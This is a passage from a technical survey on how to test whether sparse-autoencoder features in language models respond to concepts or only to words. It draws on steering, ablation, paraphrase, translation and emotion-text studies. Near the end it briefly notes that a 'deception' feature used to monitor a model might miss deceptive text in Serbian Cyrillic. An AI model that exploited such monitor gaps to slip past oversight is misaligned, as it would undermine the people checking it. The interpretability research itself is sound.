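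Ronge and colleagues chose these examples by hand to show that steering can fail, so the examples don't show how often it does. The switch to soccer is also weak evidence about the tennis feature, because almost any small disturbance might move a model from one popular sport to another. Checking this requires a control direction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), an evaluation of 23 steering methods, uses one that would work here. It is built by the same method, but from shuffled examples, which removes the link to the concept.

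The work of Shafran and Geva helps to explain why the same direction can succeed in one context and fail in another. For a small push along a direction v, the change in the total probability of the listed tokens is approximately

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv is the change that the push causes in the scores of all tokens, and r is 1 for listed tokens and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity (how much the push changes the output), responsiveness (how open the context is to the concept) and alignment (whether the change favours the listed tokens).

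Responsiveness equals √(m(1 − m)), where m is the total probability that the listed tokens already have. If capacity and alignment stay the same, a push has about 13 times as much effect where m is 20% as where it is 0.1%. Shafran and Geva measured all three factors in 16,000 web texts, using directions built from the average difference between concept and neutral text. Compared with cases where all three were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, the direction could suppress its own concept. The result of steering from a single prompt therefore depends on the prompt as well as the feature.

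### Objections to interventions

Critics point out that strong steering can take the model outside its normal range. To calculate an output score, Arad and colleagues add ten times the value of the most active feature, which may be far more than the feature being tested ever reaches in ordinary text. Shafran and Geva found that while the output stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens that were already among the model's top 2.5%. Larger shifts towards unlikely tokens happened only as fluency broke down, and mainly in two of the four models. Dramatic steering results may therefore reveal little about how the model normally works.

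Ablation is less disruptive for SAE features, because they are already zero on almost every token. Interchange intervention gives the feature a value that a real input produced, but the other activations come from a different input, so the combination may never occur naturally.

Conversely, an intervention can have no effect even though the model uses the feature. Suppose that ten neurons each carry a tenth of the evidence about a year. If a tester swaps one of them, nine still indicate 2023 and the model still answers 2024. This may be why Huang and colleagues found no effect from single neurons but clear effects from whole layers. Similarly, when the main Arabic feature is off, the other Arabic features can still contribute. Measuring changes in probability, as Bricken and colleagues did, can detect contributions too small to change the answer. But redundancy doesn't explain why groups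 of neurons chosen by description did no better than random groups of the same size.

A failed interchange intervention may also mean that the tester chose the wrong task. Huang and colleagues note that an early neuron might detect a number while a later one compares two numbers, even though both share the description "numerical values". They treat success on even one task as strong evidence for a description, and each failure as a reason to trust it less.

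Finally, a feature can be a useful detector without affecting the output. Shafran and Geva trained linear probes that could use only the directions with the most influence on the output. Depending on the model, these probes steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary ones. They were less accurate at detection, with a median accuracy of 90.4% compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Someone who only wants to know whether a concept is present would do better with an ordinary probe.

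### Which claims need an intervention

Whether a tester has to intervene depends on the claim. Bricken and colleagues, for example, distinguish the goal of showing that a network has learned a property of its data from that of showing that it uses the property to produce a particular output.

| Claim | Intervention needed? | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| The feature fires on text about coffee | No | Word lists or held-out text |
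| An alarm based on the feature will catch most harmful requests | No | Sensitivity and specificity in realistic text |
| The feature affected the model's prediction in this passage | Yes | Ablation in that passage |
| Turning the feature up will make the model write about coffee | Yes | Steering in the intended contexts, with a control direction |
| The model gets the year in its answer from this feature | Yes | Interchange intervention |

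Most descriptions cover only what makes a feature fire, because a language model wrote them from text that activates the feature. When steering with the pigeon feature led Llama 3.1 to name a robin, the result showed that the description was a poor guide to steering, not that the feature fails to fire on pigeons. An intervention also can't replace a test of firing. Ablating the Arabic feature shows what it does where it fires, but not how much Arabic text it fails to fire on.

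## Whether a feature that fires on the words responds to the concept

A feature that fires on "coffee", "espresso" and "latte" passes a word-list test for coffee. It may respond to coffee as a subject or only to those words, and its score would be the same either way. Controls such as "tea" and "gravel" don't distinguish the two, because neither kind of feature should fire on them. Similarly spelled words such as "coffin" reveal a feature that responds to part of a word, but not one that responds to the whole word.

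The informative test cases are sentences that contain the word but not the concept. "The coffee table needs varnish" has little to do with the drink, so a word detector should fire on it and a concept detector should not. Close negatives from a corpus also work when they happen to include the word. Usually, though, the tester has to write such sentences, and people can disagree about whether the concept is absent.

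### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Reasoning is a difficult example, because words such as "wait" and "therefore" accompany it without naming it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines whether supposed reasoning features respond to anything beyond such words. The researchers first selected candidates the way earlier groups had, by comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. The reasoning text came from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out thinking. The other text came from the Pile. They cut the passages to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest value in each passage, and ranked the features by Cohen's d:

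d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The researchers took the top 100 features as candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations, which differed in model, layer, dataset or ranking method. In the 14 main ones, the candidates' average d was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they did separate the two kinds of text. But for the same layer of the same Gemma 3 model, the top-100 lists from the two datasets shared only 11 to 32 features. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

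Next, the researchers found the tokens on which each candidate had its highest average value and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile. They tried eight methods, including putting three tokens at the front, scattering them through the text, and adding common pairs and triples. They then recalculated d between 500 altered and 500 unaltered passages and classified each feature by its strongest result. The shares below combine the 1,400 candidates from the main configurations.

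| Class | Effect of insertion (d) | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | 26% |

The 45% to 90% range mentioned earlier covers the first three classes together in the 14 main configurations. Including the other eight configurations widens it to 43% to 96%. These percentages include some small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, an altered passage would have a higher value than an unaltered one about 56% of the time at a d of 0.2 and about 71% of the time at a d of 0.8. Large effects alone account for 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations, and for only 1% or 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

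Taking the strongest of eight results favours the token explanation, but chance can't explain much of the effect. With 500 passages in each group, a feature that ignored the tokens would reach a d of 0.2 on any one insertion less than once in a thousand tries. Token position is a bigger problem. In the one configuration where the researchers compare the methods, putting tokens at the front worked best for 70% of features. A feature has the same value on an opening "Wait" whether a proof or a recipe follows, so these insertions show that it fires on the word without context, but not that it would still fire after text without reasoning. Scattering the tokens through the passage tests that more fairly.

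In the same configuration, the insertions raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to their mean of 558 on real reasoning text. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few large responses account for much of the apparent match. Of the 14 main configurations, this one had the smallest share of features that responded to tokens, so the match may be closer in the others.

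### Searching for counterexamples

The researchers set three conditions for calling a candidate a reasoning feature, so a candidate doesn't qualify just because it fails to respond to a few tokens. It must fire reliably on reasoning and much less on other text. It must not fire on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning. It must also keep its value when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words or a different style.

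They took up to 20 context-dependent features from each main configuration, 248 in total, and had Google's Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples. Gemini read each feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, as possible false positives, and paraphrased the feature's top passages, as possible false negatives. If M is the feature's highest value on the original reasoning passages, the thresholds were

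false positive: value above 0.5·M

false negative: value below 0.05·M

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid examples of each. It then classified the feature using all the evidence. None of the 248 features met the three conditions, and Gemini was highly confident in rejecting 236 of them. It also rejected all 126 features that the researchers examined in the other eight configurations.

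One of these features, in Gemma 3 4B, fired strongly on a plan to multiply 63 by 400 in two steps. It also fired on advice about packing china that described wrapping plates "separately" and cushioning cups "individually". It did not fire on a paraphrase about finding the time from ten-thirty to noon by adding the minutes up to eleven and the hour after that. The feature seems to respond to words for handling things one at a time. Another feature fired on directions to temple ruins. The directions used the same "to do this, you first need to" construction as the feature's reasoning passages.

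These thresholds are demanding, so the failures are clear, but it is less certain that they are failures to detect reasoning. Planning how to pack china is arguably a kind of reasoning, though not the logical deduction the researchers had in mind. Some paraphrases also lost the reasoning they were supposed to keep. In one original, the writer considers the state of AI research, recalls which areas have attracted attention, and reaches a thought. The paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature that does detect reasoning might correctly not fire on it.

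The search also shows only that counterexamples exist, not how common they are. A capable model given 50 attempts might find three sentences about coffee tables that make even a good coffee feature fire. Running the same search on a feature whose meaning is well established, such as the Arabic-script feature, would show how strongly a rejection counts against a feature.

A small steering experiment adds little evidence about whether the features respond to the concept. The researchers amplified three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They describe the changes as minimal or negative, but one feature lowered the GPQA score from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The lower score suggests that amplifying the feature damaged the model's output,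 but it doesn't show what the feature represents.

### Why an SAE might learn the cue

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* also gives a mathematical reason to expect cue detectors. Suppose that a reasoning passage produces the activation

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as "wait". The term g stands for the rest of the reasoning, which varies between passages and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. With a penalty λ on activity, the best sparse code shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero. The cue is a single large component, so it survives. The rest consists of many components with a typical size of b/√(k − 1), and the more directions there are, the fewer of them survive. On average, the share of their energy (the sum of their squares) that the code keeps is at most

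√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

With a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue keeps 64% of its energy. The rest keeps about 50% of its energy if it spreads over 4 directions, 15% over 25 and 1% over 100.

This differs from absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases from a general one. Here the SAE loses information that is spread too thinly, even if the dictionary contains every direction it needs. However, the model assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If it had one, the SAE would keep it for the same reason it keeps the cue. The calculation therefore explains how cue detectors could arise, but it can't show that reasoning is spread out this way, and the researchers present it only as motivation for their experiments.

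They also limit their conclusion to the individual features they tested, each of which was supposed to represent reasoning and nothing else. A model could still represent reasoning across many features together, or in features that respond partly to the cue and partly to the reasoning.

### Features chosen by a reasoning vocabulary

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, are more optimistic about reasoning features, although they selected theirs by words. They studied a version of Llama that had learned to reason from the outputs of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. To build a vocabulary, they compared how often words occur in R1's reasoning and in reference solutions to the same problems. They removed words that are common in books and chose ten that suggest uncertainty, reflection or exploration. They then scored every feature in an SAE with 65,536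 features:

ReasonScore = (share near the ten words) · H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

A feature's share is its average activation divided by the total for all features. "Near" means from two tokens before a listed word to three after it. H is 0 for a feature active near only one of the words and 1 for a feature equally active near all ten. Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

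A feature can get a high ReasonScore just by responding to several of the listed words, so the score can't show that it responds to reasoning. Galichin and colleagues offer two further kinds of evidence. In one experiment they amplified ten of the 46 features. The best of these raised the model's AIME score from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more correct answers out of 30, and another made its reasoning on a different mathematics benchmark 20.5% longer. Amplifying a feature that only detects words could also have such effects. If it makes the model write "wait" more often, the model may go on to check its work, because that is what usually follows "wait" in its training data.

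The second kind of evidence is harder to explain by cue words alone. The researchers trained an SAE on the original Llama, before it had learned to reason, and found no features with nearly the same directions as the 46. When they trained that SAE further on the original Llama's activations while it read reasoning text, 4% of the 46 appeared. When they used both reasoning text and the reasoning model, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on the order of training. The original Llama had read the same cue words, so a feature that responds only to those words should have appeared without the reasoning model. But the researchers acknowledge that training can also rotate a feature's direction until it no longer counts as a match. A feature could also be new because it helps the reasoning model decide what to write next, and still need a cue word to activate it.

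The later study used the same SAE but chose its own candidates by Cohen's d. Of those, 77% responded to inserted tokens with the mathematics dataset and 59% with the general one. None of the 40 others that Gemini examined met the conditions. These results make it more likely that many of these 46 features are also cue detectors, but nobody has run the same tests on them.

Other causal evidence has the same limitation. Chen, Plaat and van Stein report in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* that copying a few features from a run with written reasoning into a run without it can raise the log-probability of the answer. The copied features evidently carry something useful, but the result doesn't show whether words or reasoning activated them.

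### One word with two meanings

Ambiguous words provide cleaner cases because the same word expresses different concepts in different sentences. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, took 407 nouns and verbs from texts in which people had marked the sense of each word. They paired sentences in all four combinations of same or different target word and same or different meaning. For example, two sentences that use "bank" for a lender and for a riverside share only the word, while sentences that use "bank" and a synonym share only the meaning.

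For each pair, they compared the neuron activations on the target words. To see whether the word or the meaning mattered more, they calculated

R = (overlap from word alone − overlap from meaning alone) / (overlap from both − overlap from neither)

A positive R means that sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. R was positive in all nine models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the influence of meaning grew but remained smaller than that of the word. Synonyms rarely match exactly in meaning, which probably lowers the overlap from meaning and makes R somewhat too high.

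Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at SAE features in GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models. They counted a feature as blending two senses if it fired for both and its activations for the two differed by a Cohen's d of less than 0.5. Between 18% and 36% of the features active on the tested words blended senses, depending on the model and layer. In GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same shares. The shares exclude features that never fire on the tested words.

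The classification of any one feature is rough because there were only about ten sentences per sense. A feature with a true d of 0.8 would score below 0.5 about a quarter of the time. Some blending is also unavoidable in models that read from left to right. In "The bank was steep", the clue comes after "bank", so no feature could reflect the right sense on that token. BERT can use the words on both sides, and its R fell slightly lower than GPT-2's, to 0.21, but also stayed above zero.

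A blended feature may not be a word detector either. Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is a GPT-2 feature that Neuronpedia describes as "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It fires on 47.5% of all inputs and doesn't distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They conclude that it encodes the form of words. But a feature that fires on so many unrelated words can't identify any of them, so it may track something much more general. Neuronpedia's description is wrong in any case, and a list of intensifying adjectives might not have exposed the error, because the feature would probably have fired on many of them.

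### Python keywords in comments and strings

In programming languages, a computer can verify that a word is present and its concept absent. The word "break" in Python code ends a loop, but it has no such function inside a comment. Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, uses this to study neurons in a small Python model from OpenAI with eight layers. For each of 58 keywords and built-in names, he generated 50 checker prompts in which the token occurs without its usual role. They were of five kinds:

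| Location of the token | Example for "break" |
|---|---|
| String | `msg = "for break results"` |
| Comment | `x = 42 # break` |
| Part of a variable name | `breakdown_count = 5` |
| Dictionary key | `{"break": True}` |
| Printed string | `print("break time")` |

A program confirmed that every prompt was valid Python, contained the token and lacked the construct. Wilam calls a neuron concept-only if it is consistently active on real uses of the construct but not active on these prompts.

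The results depended on the kind of keyword. In the sixth layer, at the strictest threshold, 10 of the 16 neurons (62.5%) for six simple statements such as "break" and "import" were concept-only. For 18 constructs with more parts, such as loops and function definitions, the figure was 32 of 55 (58%). For 34 built-in names such as "print" and "len", it was 0 of 36. One would expect this if the model relies on the token when the token is nearly enough to identify the concept. However, Wilam kept only neurons that respond to a built-in in every type of construct, which excludes any that track its role in a particular context.

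These high percentages come from the most favourable layer and threshold, and from few neurons. At the lowest threshold, the figures in the same layer were 30%, 9% and 3%. The example checker prompts are also much shorter than many real programs, so a concept-only neuron might be responding to length or general structure rather than the concept. The built-in names provide a partial check, because their checker prompts were similar and their real uses came from the same programs. A neuron that responded to longer programs in general should have shown up as concept-only for them too, but at the strictest threshold none did. Wilam didn't intervene on the neurons, so it isn't clear whether the model uses them, and the same pattern may not hold for SAE features or ordinary prose.

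### Testing a particular feature

To find out what one feature responds to, a tester needs four kinds of text. For coffee, they might look like this:

| Text | Example | Word detector | Concept detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and concept | "She drank her coffee" | Fires | Fires |
| Word only | "He varnished the coffee table" | Fires | Does not fire |
| Concept only | "The barista steamed the milk" | Does not fire | Fires |
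| Neither | "The train was late" | Does not fire | Does not fire |

An ordinary word list covers the first and last rows, where the two kinds of detector behave alike. Texts for the third row resemble passages that researchers have written to convey an emotion without naming it. The second row tests whether a detector depends on the word.

The words in that row should include both those in the feature's description and the tokens that most strongly activate it, since the two may differ. Any clue to a word's meaning has to come before it, so "coffee table" is a weak example unless earlier text, such as a sentence about polishing furniture, makes the meaning clear. Someone should also confirm that the concept is absent before seeing whether the feature fires, or they may be tempted to reclassify awkward cases afterwards. If the tester inserts words into existing text, inserting random words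 in the same places shows how much of any change comes from disrupting the text.

The tester should then report how often and how strongly the feature fires, rather than stopping at the first counterexample. If it fires on none of 60 word-only texts, the tester can be 95% confident that its true rate on such texts is below 5%. If it fires on all 60 as strongly as on real mentions of coffee, it is responding to the word. Many features will probably fall in between, and for those the rate is more informative than labeling them as responding to the word or the concept.

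This is too much work for a whole dictionary. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes a quicker screen, in which a language model reads ten strong activations of each of 1,000 sampled features. A feature passes if one concept is the best explanation for at least six of them and no surface rule, such as an exact token or a fixed phrase, is sufficient. The screen can help a researcher choose which features to test fully. But the language model is given only text on which the feature fired. If all ten passages contain "coffee", it may reject a true coffee feature, because the passages can't show whether the feature stays inactive on "coffee table".

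Some words, such as "photosynthesis", hardly ever occur in natural sentences unrelated to their concept, except when the word is quoted or listed. For such a concept, the second row is almost empty, so the tester has to rely on text that leaves the word out.

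## Whether a feature fires when the words are missing

A feature for grief should fire on a story about a widow who still sets the table for two, even if the story never mentions grief. If it fires only on words such as "grief" and "mourning", it could pass a word-list test and still miss every passage that shows the emotion without naming it.

A tester can remove the usual words for a concept by paraphrasing or translating the text, or by describing a situation that implies the concept without naming it. The second method is the harder test, because a translation still names the concept. A Serbian sentence about disease, for example, still contains a word for disease. With either method, the new text has to express the same concept. Some of the paraphrases that stopped supposed reasoning features from firing had also removed the reasoning.

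### Emotion without emotion words

Most datasets for studying emotion in language models name the emotion in the text. A probe that separates "I am furious" from a neutral sentence may have detected anger or only the word "furious". To tell these apart, Keeman (2026), a clinical psychologist, wrote 480 short texts, all in the third person, and released them in April 2026 in *AIPsy-Affect*.

| Set | Texts | Content |
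|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 192 | Situations that imply an intense emotion |
| Matched neutral | 192 | The same scenes with nothing at stake |
| Moderate | 48 | Milder versions of the emotional situations |
| Vivid neutral | 48 | Detailed scenes without human stakes, such as a lathe cutting brass |

The emotional texts cover rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion has 24 texts, four for each of six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. Every emotion occurs in every kind of situation, so a tester can distinguish a feature for grief from one for inheritance.

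A text about rage can't contain "furious", any close synonym, a related form such as "fury", or a phrase such as "lost his temper". Keeman checked the texts against lists of emotion words and rewrote any that broke the rule.

In one rage text, a father has thrown papers across the floor. His daughter's college fund is empty, and his brother's signature is on six withdrawals, each just small enough to avoid a report. The brother had recently urged him to save more for her. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again. In the neutral version, the father has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by 4%, the brother co-signed the account when it opened, and the six transactions are automatic deposits. The father picks up his phone to check the account online, then updates a spreadsheet.

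The two versions have the same characters and objects and are almost the same length (82 and 81 words). A feature for family finances should fire about equally on both, while a feature for anger should fire only on the first.

### Checking the texts

Keeman ran three existing tools on the texts. One was a neural classifier that reads words in context. On average, it gave the emotional texts a 44% probability of being emotional, compared with 24% for their neutral versions and 29% for the moderate set. But it named the right emotion for only 10 of the 192 emotional texts (5.2%), compared with 82.5% of the texts in a comparison set that did contain emotion words.

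Random guessing among the classifier's seven answers would be right about 14% of the time, so 5.2% is surprisingly low. The classifier tended to answer disgust for most of the emotions. It also probably labeled many of the texts neutral, which counts as wrong.

The low score is good evidence that the texts don't reveal the emotion by naming it. But it also means we can't use the classifier to confirm that a text meant to convey grief does so, and Keeman reports no test with human readers. If a grief feature doesn't fire on one of these texts, the reason may be that the text doesn't convey grief.

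### Perfect scores from probes

Keeman had already used an earlier version of the set, with 96 emotional and 96 neutral texts, in *Whether, Not Which* (2026). Keeman trained linear probes on the activations of the base and instruction-tuned versions of two Llama models and one Gemma model. The probes separated emotional from neutral texts perfectly in all six models, with an AUROC of 1.000. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a random emotional text a higher score than a random neutral one.

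Identifying the specific emotion was slightly harder. Probes for the eight emotions had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 on texts without emotion words, compared with at least 0.999 on texts with them. The drop was 1% to 2% in the larger models and 4% to 7% in the smallest. Probes trained only on texts with emotion words still scored 0.81 to 0.94 on texts without them, so the models use much of the same representation for both.

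The emotional texts in this earlier set were richer and more detailed than the neutral ones, so a probe could have learned to detect vivid writing. Keeman tested this with 24 vivid neutral texts, and the probe classified none of them as emotional.

These results are about probes, not SAE features. A probe learns from labelled examples and can draw on every activation in a layer, so it can succeed even if no single SAE feature carries the information. For example, probes identified first letters better than any SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested.

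No published study seems to have run SAE features on AIPsy-Affect, and the list of projects from Keido Labs, Keeman's research group, doesn't include one. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) identified suitable features, an average of 251 per model, that account for a substantial part of the causal effect on the model's emotion predictions. Running those features on the matched pairs would show whether they fire when the emotion isn't named.

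### The words that remain

Removing emotion words doesn't remove every clue in the vocabulary. The college-fund pair still contrasts "withdrawal" with "deposits", and the texts written without emotion words include "died" and "death" eight times each. A feature that responds only to words about death could fire on some of the grief texts but not on their neutral versions, and so look like a grief feature that fires even without the word "grief".

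VADER, another of Keeman's tools, scores a text mainly by adding up positive and negative values for individual words, so its results give an idea of how much these words matter. Keeman's test statistics imply that, given one random emotional text and one random neutral text, VADER rates the emotional one as more negative about 69% of the time, while the contextual classifier rates it as more emotional about 73% of the time. A tool that mostly adds up word scores therefore does almost as well as one that reads the words in context.

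Keeman argues that this isn't a leak of emotion words. None of the 441 strongly positive or negative words that VADER found names an emotion, and VADER's median scores for most emotions have the wrong sign. Texts about amazement, for example, score as negative and texts about grief as slightly positive. The argument is convincing for emotion words, but a probe or feature can rely on any words that occur more often in the emotional texts, whatever their VADER scores.

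The perfect probe scores have the same weakness. They appeared early, between layers 3 and 6, which Keeman interprets as the model rapidly detecting emotional significance before it identifies the specific emotion. Early detection would also make sense if the probe were combining clues from individual words. A useful comparison would be a classifier that is given only which words each text contains, trained and tested on the same texts as the probe. If it also scored close to 1.000, the probe's score would be weak evidence that the model understands the situation.

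### The same sentence in Serbian

Translation changes the words more thoroughly than a paraphrase does. Serbian is especially useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing the wording or meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to test SAE features in Gemma 3 27B.

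Karne took 300 sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, with professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an English paraphrase of each sentence and translated it into the other two languages. Native speakers then checked the paraphrases and corrected any that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

The test included only features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence. A feature's Neuronpedia description also had to name a topic or meaning rather than a language or form of words. Karne then counted how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

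| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Unrelated English sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 78.5% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 81.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 94.0% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 94.7% |

The miss rate for Serbian, averaged over the two alphabets, rose from 21.1% at layer 16 to 30.1% at layer 53, while the rate for English paraphrases fell by half. Smaller models did worse on Serbian. In the deepest layer that Karne tested in each model, the Serbian miss rate was 32.6% for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and 53.8% for the 1-billion-parameter version.

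Most of the features carried over to Serbian. Even at layer 53, they fired on about 65% of the Cyrillic versions, compared with under 3% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. They were less selective at layer 16, where they fired on more than a fifth of unrelated sentences, so some of the apparent successes there were probably coincidences.

Karne chose features because they fired on both an English and a Russian version of the sentence. This favours those two languages over Serbian and makes the gap between languages look larger than it is. As Karne points out, it also probably makes the Serbian miss rates lower than they would be for features in general, since it excludes features that work only in English.

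The comparison between alphabets is more reliable, because Karne didn't use either Serbian version to select features. If anything, selecting on Russian should have favoured Cyrillic, yet features missed the Cyrillic versions more often. The difference can't come from meaning or wording. Karne suggests that Serbian Cyrillic is rare in the training data, which fits the results, but the study didn't test this directly. The Cyrillic versions also split into about 14% more tokens. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in how many features the two versions of a sentence shared, but that analysis didn't cover the miss rates.

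### Where Karne read the features

Karne recorded each feature only at the last token of a sentence, which is usually a full stop, whereas a word-list test records it on the listed word. If a disease feature fires on the Serbian word for disease but is no longer active by the end of the sentence, Karne would count a miss, and a test using a list of Serbian words would count a hit. Word order also differs between languages, so the concept may come near the end of a sentence in one language and near the start in another.

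The method also didn't check whether a feature's description fits the sentence. A feature described as "diseases and conditions" missed the Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases, which is a clear failure. But in roughly eight of the 20 additional examples that Karne lists, the description has little to do with the sentence. A feature described as "social media platforms" fired on a sentence about how well tigers climb and swim, and one described as "grains and cereals" fired on advice about drinking water before bed. Neither sentence contains the concept described, so a feature that misses the Serbian version hasn't failed to detect that concept. The miss rates measure how consistently a feature responds to different versions of a sentence, which isn't quite the same as how often it detects the concept in its description.

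The English paraphrases were also fairly light. Karne told Claude to keep names, numbers and technical terms unchanged, so many of the words that activated a feature probably remained. Features may well fail to fire more often when those words are gone.

### What an English word list would have shown

A tester checking the description "diseases and conditions" might list "malaria", "asthma" and "diabetes", and the feature would probably fire on most of them. The tester would then accept the description, which might be correct for English. But the result wouldn't suggest that the feature is less reliable in Serbian, and a longer English list or better English controls wouldn't help.

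This matters most when people rely on the feature to find things. Karne gives the example of a feature described as "deception". Someone who used it to monitor a model might catch deceptive text in English and miss the same text in Serbian Cyrillic.

A tester could easily improve the list by adding translations. For example, the list could include the Serbian word for disease as both "bolest" and "болест", and the tester could report sensitivity separately for each language and alphabet. This would reveal features that depend on particular languages. To test whether a feature fires for a concept that the text never names, the tester would still need texts like Keeman's.

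### Misses that don't mean the concept is lost

A feature can stop firing after a small change in its value. This is clearest in TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features in such SAEs stay active after a paraphrase. In one case, the SAE could keep 128 features, and a feature that ranked 128th fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, so it was set to zero.

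This happened mostly to rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. In SAEs for GPT-2, raising k, the number of features kept active, from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%. A larger k lets in weaker features, which even a slight change can push out. Among the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

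Rare features had a sensitivity of 65% to 67% in Gemma 2 9B but 93% to 99% in a small Qwen model. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before applying the SAE, so the rates for single tokens may differ. Some rare features may represent a particular wording, in which case they should not fire on a paraphrase that removes it.

Karne's SAEs instead use a separate threshold for each feature, but a small drop in a feature's score could still take it below its threshold. The tester should therefore record the score before the SAE applies the threshold. If a grief feature scores just below its threshold on a text without emotion words and far lower on the neutral version, it is still responding to the difference between the two texts.

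Adding an adjective to a noun can stop a feature from firing, even though the noun still applies. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun with and without adjectives, as in "shovel" and "yellow shovel", and found that some features dropped out when they added an adjective.

Different features may also fire when the same concept is expressed in other words. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared texts that express the same content in different forms, such as a mathematical problem in symbols and in words. On average, two forms shared only 15% of their most specific features in GPT-2 and 18% in Gemma 2 9B. But when the analysis included all features, texts on the same topic were more similar to each other than to texts on other topics. The model can therefore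 preserve a concept across different wordings even when no single feature does, which is another reason to test features in groups.

### A test that could settle the question

Before running Keeman's texts, a tester could choose emotion features whose descriptions name an emotion. The tester would then confirm that each feature fires on text containing the emotion's name, and compare its highest value in each emotional text with its highest value in the neutral version. The two versions' matched length matters because longer texts, like longer words, give a feature more chances to fire at random.

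Choosing the features in advance matters because each emotion has only 24 pairs. If 16,384 features took random values, about 13 of them would be higher on the emotional version in at least 20 of the 24 pairs. A tester who searched the whole dictionary for the best grief feature could easily pick one of these.

The texts for the other seven emotions are useful controls, because a feature that fires on grief, terror and rage alike may detect distress in general. The tester could also put situational words such as "died" or "withdrawal" into new neutral scenes to see whether the words alone make the feature fire. Human readers should also name the emotion in each text, so that the tester can set aside unclear texts.

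For paraphrases, the best control is a version with the same words in a random order. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, use this to calculate how much of a feature's activation survives:

retention = (value on new text − baseline) / (value on original − baseline)

The baseline is the feature's value on an unrelated text. The score is the median retention for paraphrases minus the median for shuffled texts. A feature that keeps 80% of its activation after a paraphrase and 30% after shuffling scores 0.5. A positive score is informative because the shuffled text keeps every original word, while the paraphrase loses some.

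Lin and colleagues also offer a quicker check that needs no new text. They calculate how strongly each earlier token influences the feature's value, convert these influences into shares p that add up to 1, and measure how widely they spread:

H = −Σ p·log₂ p

H is 0 if one token has all the influence and 7 if 128 tokens share it equally. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" was near the bottom of the range, while one for expressions of uncertainty reached 5.0. H can separate features with similar descriptions. For example, two features might both be described as being about beauty, but one fires on the word and the other on a scene that the text describes as beautiful.

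Across 96 features that fired more on reasoning text, H had a correlation of only 0.27 with the paraphrase score, so H can't replace the paraphrase test. A feature can also draw on many tokens without representing the situation they describe. But if nearly all of a grief feature's influence comes from one token, it is unlikely to fire on the example of the widow's table.

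## Whether a test is independent when words and description share a source

Few testers have time to write word lists or stories for thousands of features, so they use a language model, often the same one that wrote the features' descriptions. If the model misinterpreted the passages that activate a feature, the same error may appear in the word list, and the feature may pass the test even though its description is wrong.

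A test can lose its independence in four ways:

- The list repeats words from the passages behind the description.
- One language model writes the description, writes the list and judges the result.
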